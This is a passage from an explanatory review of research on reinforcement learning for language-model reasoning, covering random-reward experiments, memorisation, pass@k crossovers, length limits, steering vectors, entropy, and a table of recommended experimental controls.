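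The later *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B also improved with wrong rewards, while Llama and OLMo models did not, and attributed Qwen's gains to memorised answers. However, Chen and colleagues obtained gains from random rewards in a Llama model trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The effect is therefore not peculiar to Qwen, but the Llama model's sources were also contaminated with MATH-500.

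In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that memorisation is not the whole explanation. They generated new arithmetic word problems and trained copies of OLMo-2 that its developers had published from different stages of its training. In the copy from the end of general pretraining, random rewards raised the score by only 4.3 points on average, while correct rewards raised it by 79.5. In a copy from shortly after the developers switched to more selective training data, random rewards raised the score by 26.8 points on average, from a start of 13.5%.

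Four of the eight runs behind that average reached between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four gained little or nothing on average. Across 12 copies from this later stage, the average effect ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three. A single run on one copy could therefore have shown a large gain, little change or a loss.

Mao and colleagues also trained an earlier and a later copy on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs per condition.

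| Source of the answers | Average gain, earlier copy | Average gain, later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later copy | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later copy gained more from identical data, so the difference depends partly on the learner. The quality of the rewarded answers, which is central to Chen and colleagues' account, cannot explain all of it.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and put the answer on a marked line. In the best of 32 runs, the score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no score exceeded 23%. Since there was no problem to solve, this training could hardly have taught the model arithmetic. Mao and colleagues think it brought out an ability the model already had, but concede that the model may only have learned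 a better way of producing answers. Counting the correct answers that the model gave in the wrong format before training would show how much of the gain came from formatting.

The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) describes the cause of gains from random rewards as an open question. Memorisation probably inflated the original result on MATH-500, but experiments on OLMo-2 show that random rewards can also raise scores on problems no model has seen.

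### New solutions or more reliable ones?

Even with correct rewards, a higher score may mean only that a model finds its old solutions more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

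1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. The untrained model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. The trained model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average score is far higher, 45% to 6%. With 256 attempts per problem, the untrained model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

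Yue and colleagues found this crossover on every mathematics test they used. On one test, a 32-billion-parameter model with 128 attempts per problem scored about nine points higher before training than after. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems that the models solved on a primary-school test. The untrained model had valid reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely but does not add new ones.

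The crossover could plausibly occur without a permanent limit on what training can achieve. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no right answer, and the model learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, training on easier problems can make the rare solution even less likely. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) similarly interprets crossovers as a shift of probability between problems, not as a limit on what training can achieve.

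*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a model had failed to solve in 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so the gains were not visible in the total. Some of these changes could be due to chance. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Retesting the untrained model on the same problems would show how many it newly solves without training. A second experiment avoids this difficulty. When the researchers trained only on problems where none of eight attempts had succeeded, overall pass@256 rose above the untrained model's.

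Prompts can distort these comparisons too. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) examined a model that can answer with or without reasoning at length. Training seemed to expand the range of problems the model could solve, but mainly when the untrained model used for comparison had a prompt that suppressed long reasoning. When both the trained and untrained models could reason at length, the large expansion disappeared, and 100 steps of training raised the single-attempt score by 2.6 or 7.2 points, depending on the prompt used in training.

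Length limits have a similar effect. If a model finishes 50% of its answers within the limit and 80% of those are right, it scores 40%. Training that gets it to finish 90% raises the score to 72%, even if finished answers are no more accurate. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the models they started from, all of which already reasoned at length. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing in time accounted for 82% of the changes Yang measured.

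With enough room to finish, the trained models mostly gave correct answers more often rather than solving new problems. Yang counted a problem as new only if the original model had finished eight answers and got all eight wrong, then subtracted the reverse cases. New problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, by sampling the models again or reading their answers, and confirmed 3.5% of them.

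This is strong evidence that most of the gain in these models came from finishing and reliability, but it does not rule out that reinforcement learning can teach something new. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and Yang's had already learned long reasoning by imitation, which left less for reinforcement learning to add. Much longer training on problems slightly too hard for a model could produce a different result.

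### Steering an untrained model

If training mainly teaches a model when to use its existing skills, prompting the untrained model to use those skills at the right moments should produce similar results. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) tests this prediction.

The researchers sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a *steering vector*, a list of numbers that pushes the untrained model toward that step when added to its internal activity. They had the untrained model write the answers. Whenever the trained model would have chosen a different token, they identified the kind of step the trained model was taking and applied the matching vector to the untrained model.

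For four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, steering closed an average of 76% of the gap between the untrained and trained scores while changing about 5–12% of the tokens. For four models that had learned by imitating a stronger model, it closed an average of about 8% of the gap. (The paper's figure of 11% seems to include a fifth model that had both kinds of training.) Yue and colleagues also found that imitation, unlike reinforcement learning, widened the range of problems a model could solve.

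Venhoff and colleagues ran negative controls on two of the models, for which the full method closed about 77% of the gap. With random vectors of the same size, both models did worse than with no steering. Choosing the kind of step at random closed only 20–28% of the gap. Steering at random places made the small model worse and closed 28% of the gap for the large one. Both the content of the vectors and the timing of the steering therefore matter.

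However, the trained model supplied the data for the vectors and decided when to use them, so the untrained model did not reach these scores by itself. Steering also did worse than average for the two largest models on the harder mathematics tests, where it closed only 49–60% of the gap.

The starting scores are also suspicious. The untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 69.5% on primary-school problems, below the 71.5% of its 7-billion-parameter relative, and it also scored lower on MATH-500. The prompt, the answer format or the 2,048-token limit probably lowered its scores. Some of the gain that steering recovered may therefore come from better formatting or from finishing within the token limit. Random vectors do not control for this, but repeating the experiment with the best available prompt for each untrained model would.

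*NeuReasoner* (2026) used prompting alone to guide untrained models through structured reasoning steps, and matched or beat trained reasoning in several domains. It was less successful at reproducing how trained models handle risk and uncertainty.

### Does lower entropy cause higher scores?

Researchers also try to use policy entropy to explain training. In a language model, it measures how spread out the probabilities for the next token are. Entropy can be high even if the model reaches the same solution every time, because the probability may be spread only over different ways to word it.

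Entropy usually falls as scores rise. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted the relation with a simple curve:

R = −a · eᴴ + b

Here R is the score, H is the entropy, and a and b are constants estimated from the training run. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the score is 26% at an entropy of 1 nat and 56% at 0.2 nats. It cannot exceed 60%, the value at zero entropy. The curve therefore predicts that a model stops improving once its entropy reaches zero, and a researcher could estimate the maximum score early in training.

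Cui and colleagues also derived an approximate rule for how entropy changes. Entropy falls when the model already assigns high probability to the answers that earn high rewards, and rises when it assigns them low probability. Their remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, limit updates on the tokens that contribute most to the fall. If these remedies allow a model to reach the same score with more entropy left, the constants in the curve depend on the training method. The curve would then describe how a particular method behaves, without showing that a higher score requires losing entropy.

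Chen and colleagues' experiments show that a fall in entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a higher score, which makes it harder to argue that one causes the other. Under Cui and colleagues' rule, random rewards should leave entropy unchanged, because they are unrelated to how likely the model is to give each response. But entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and scores could improve in both cases. On harder training problems, a model could also become more certain without becoming more accurate.

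These experiments used random rewards, so the curve may still predict ordinary training with correct rewards well. Testing for a causal effect in that setting would require keeping the rewards correct and changing entropy in several ways, as with effective rank. The evidence from other methods is mixed so far. Chen and colleagues cite studies that improved scores by deliberately reducing entropy and others that recommend preventing its collapse.

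### Controls for a convincing study

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a meaningless reward as a control. The disputes over baselines, memorisation and pass@k suggest further checks.

| Other possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The starting score was too low | Search for a good prompt, template and answer parser for the untrained model, with the same effort as for the trained one |
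| The model learned the answer format | Train another copy with rewards for format alone |
| Training strengthens old habits whatever the reward | Train several copies with random rewards |
| The model remembers the test | Use newly written problems, and old ones with changed numbers |
| The model finishes more often | Report unfinished answers separately, and test both models with a higher length limit |
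| The model finds old solutions more reliably | Compare pass@k, read the reasoning, and retest the untrained model on apparently new successes |
| The result depends on one model or one lucky run | Use at least two model families and several training runs of each |

A random-reward control takes about as much compute as a run with real rewards, but it can change how the results are interpreted. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for correct answers raised its MATH-500 score by only 7.7 points more than the same training with random rewards.

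The controls a study needs depend on its claim. Yang's measurements show that reinforcement learning can produce a model that finishes its answers within a length limit, which may be enough for a company that needs short answers. Showing that the model has learned to solve new problems requires comparing it with the same model before reinforcement learning, given a good prompt, enough tokens and many attempts.
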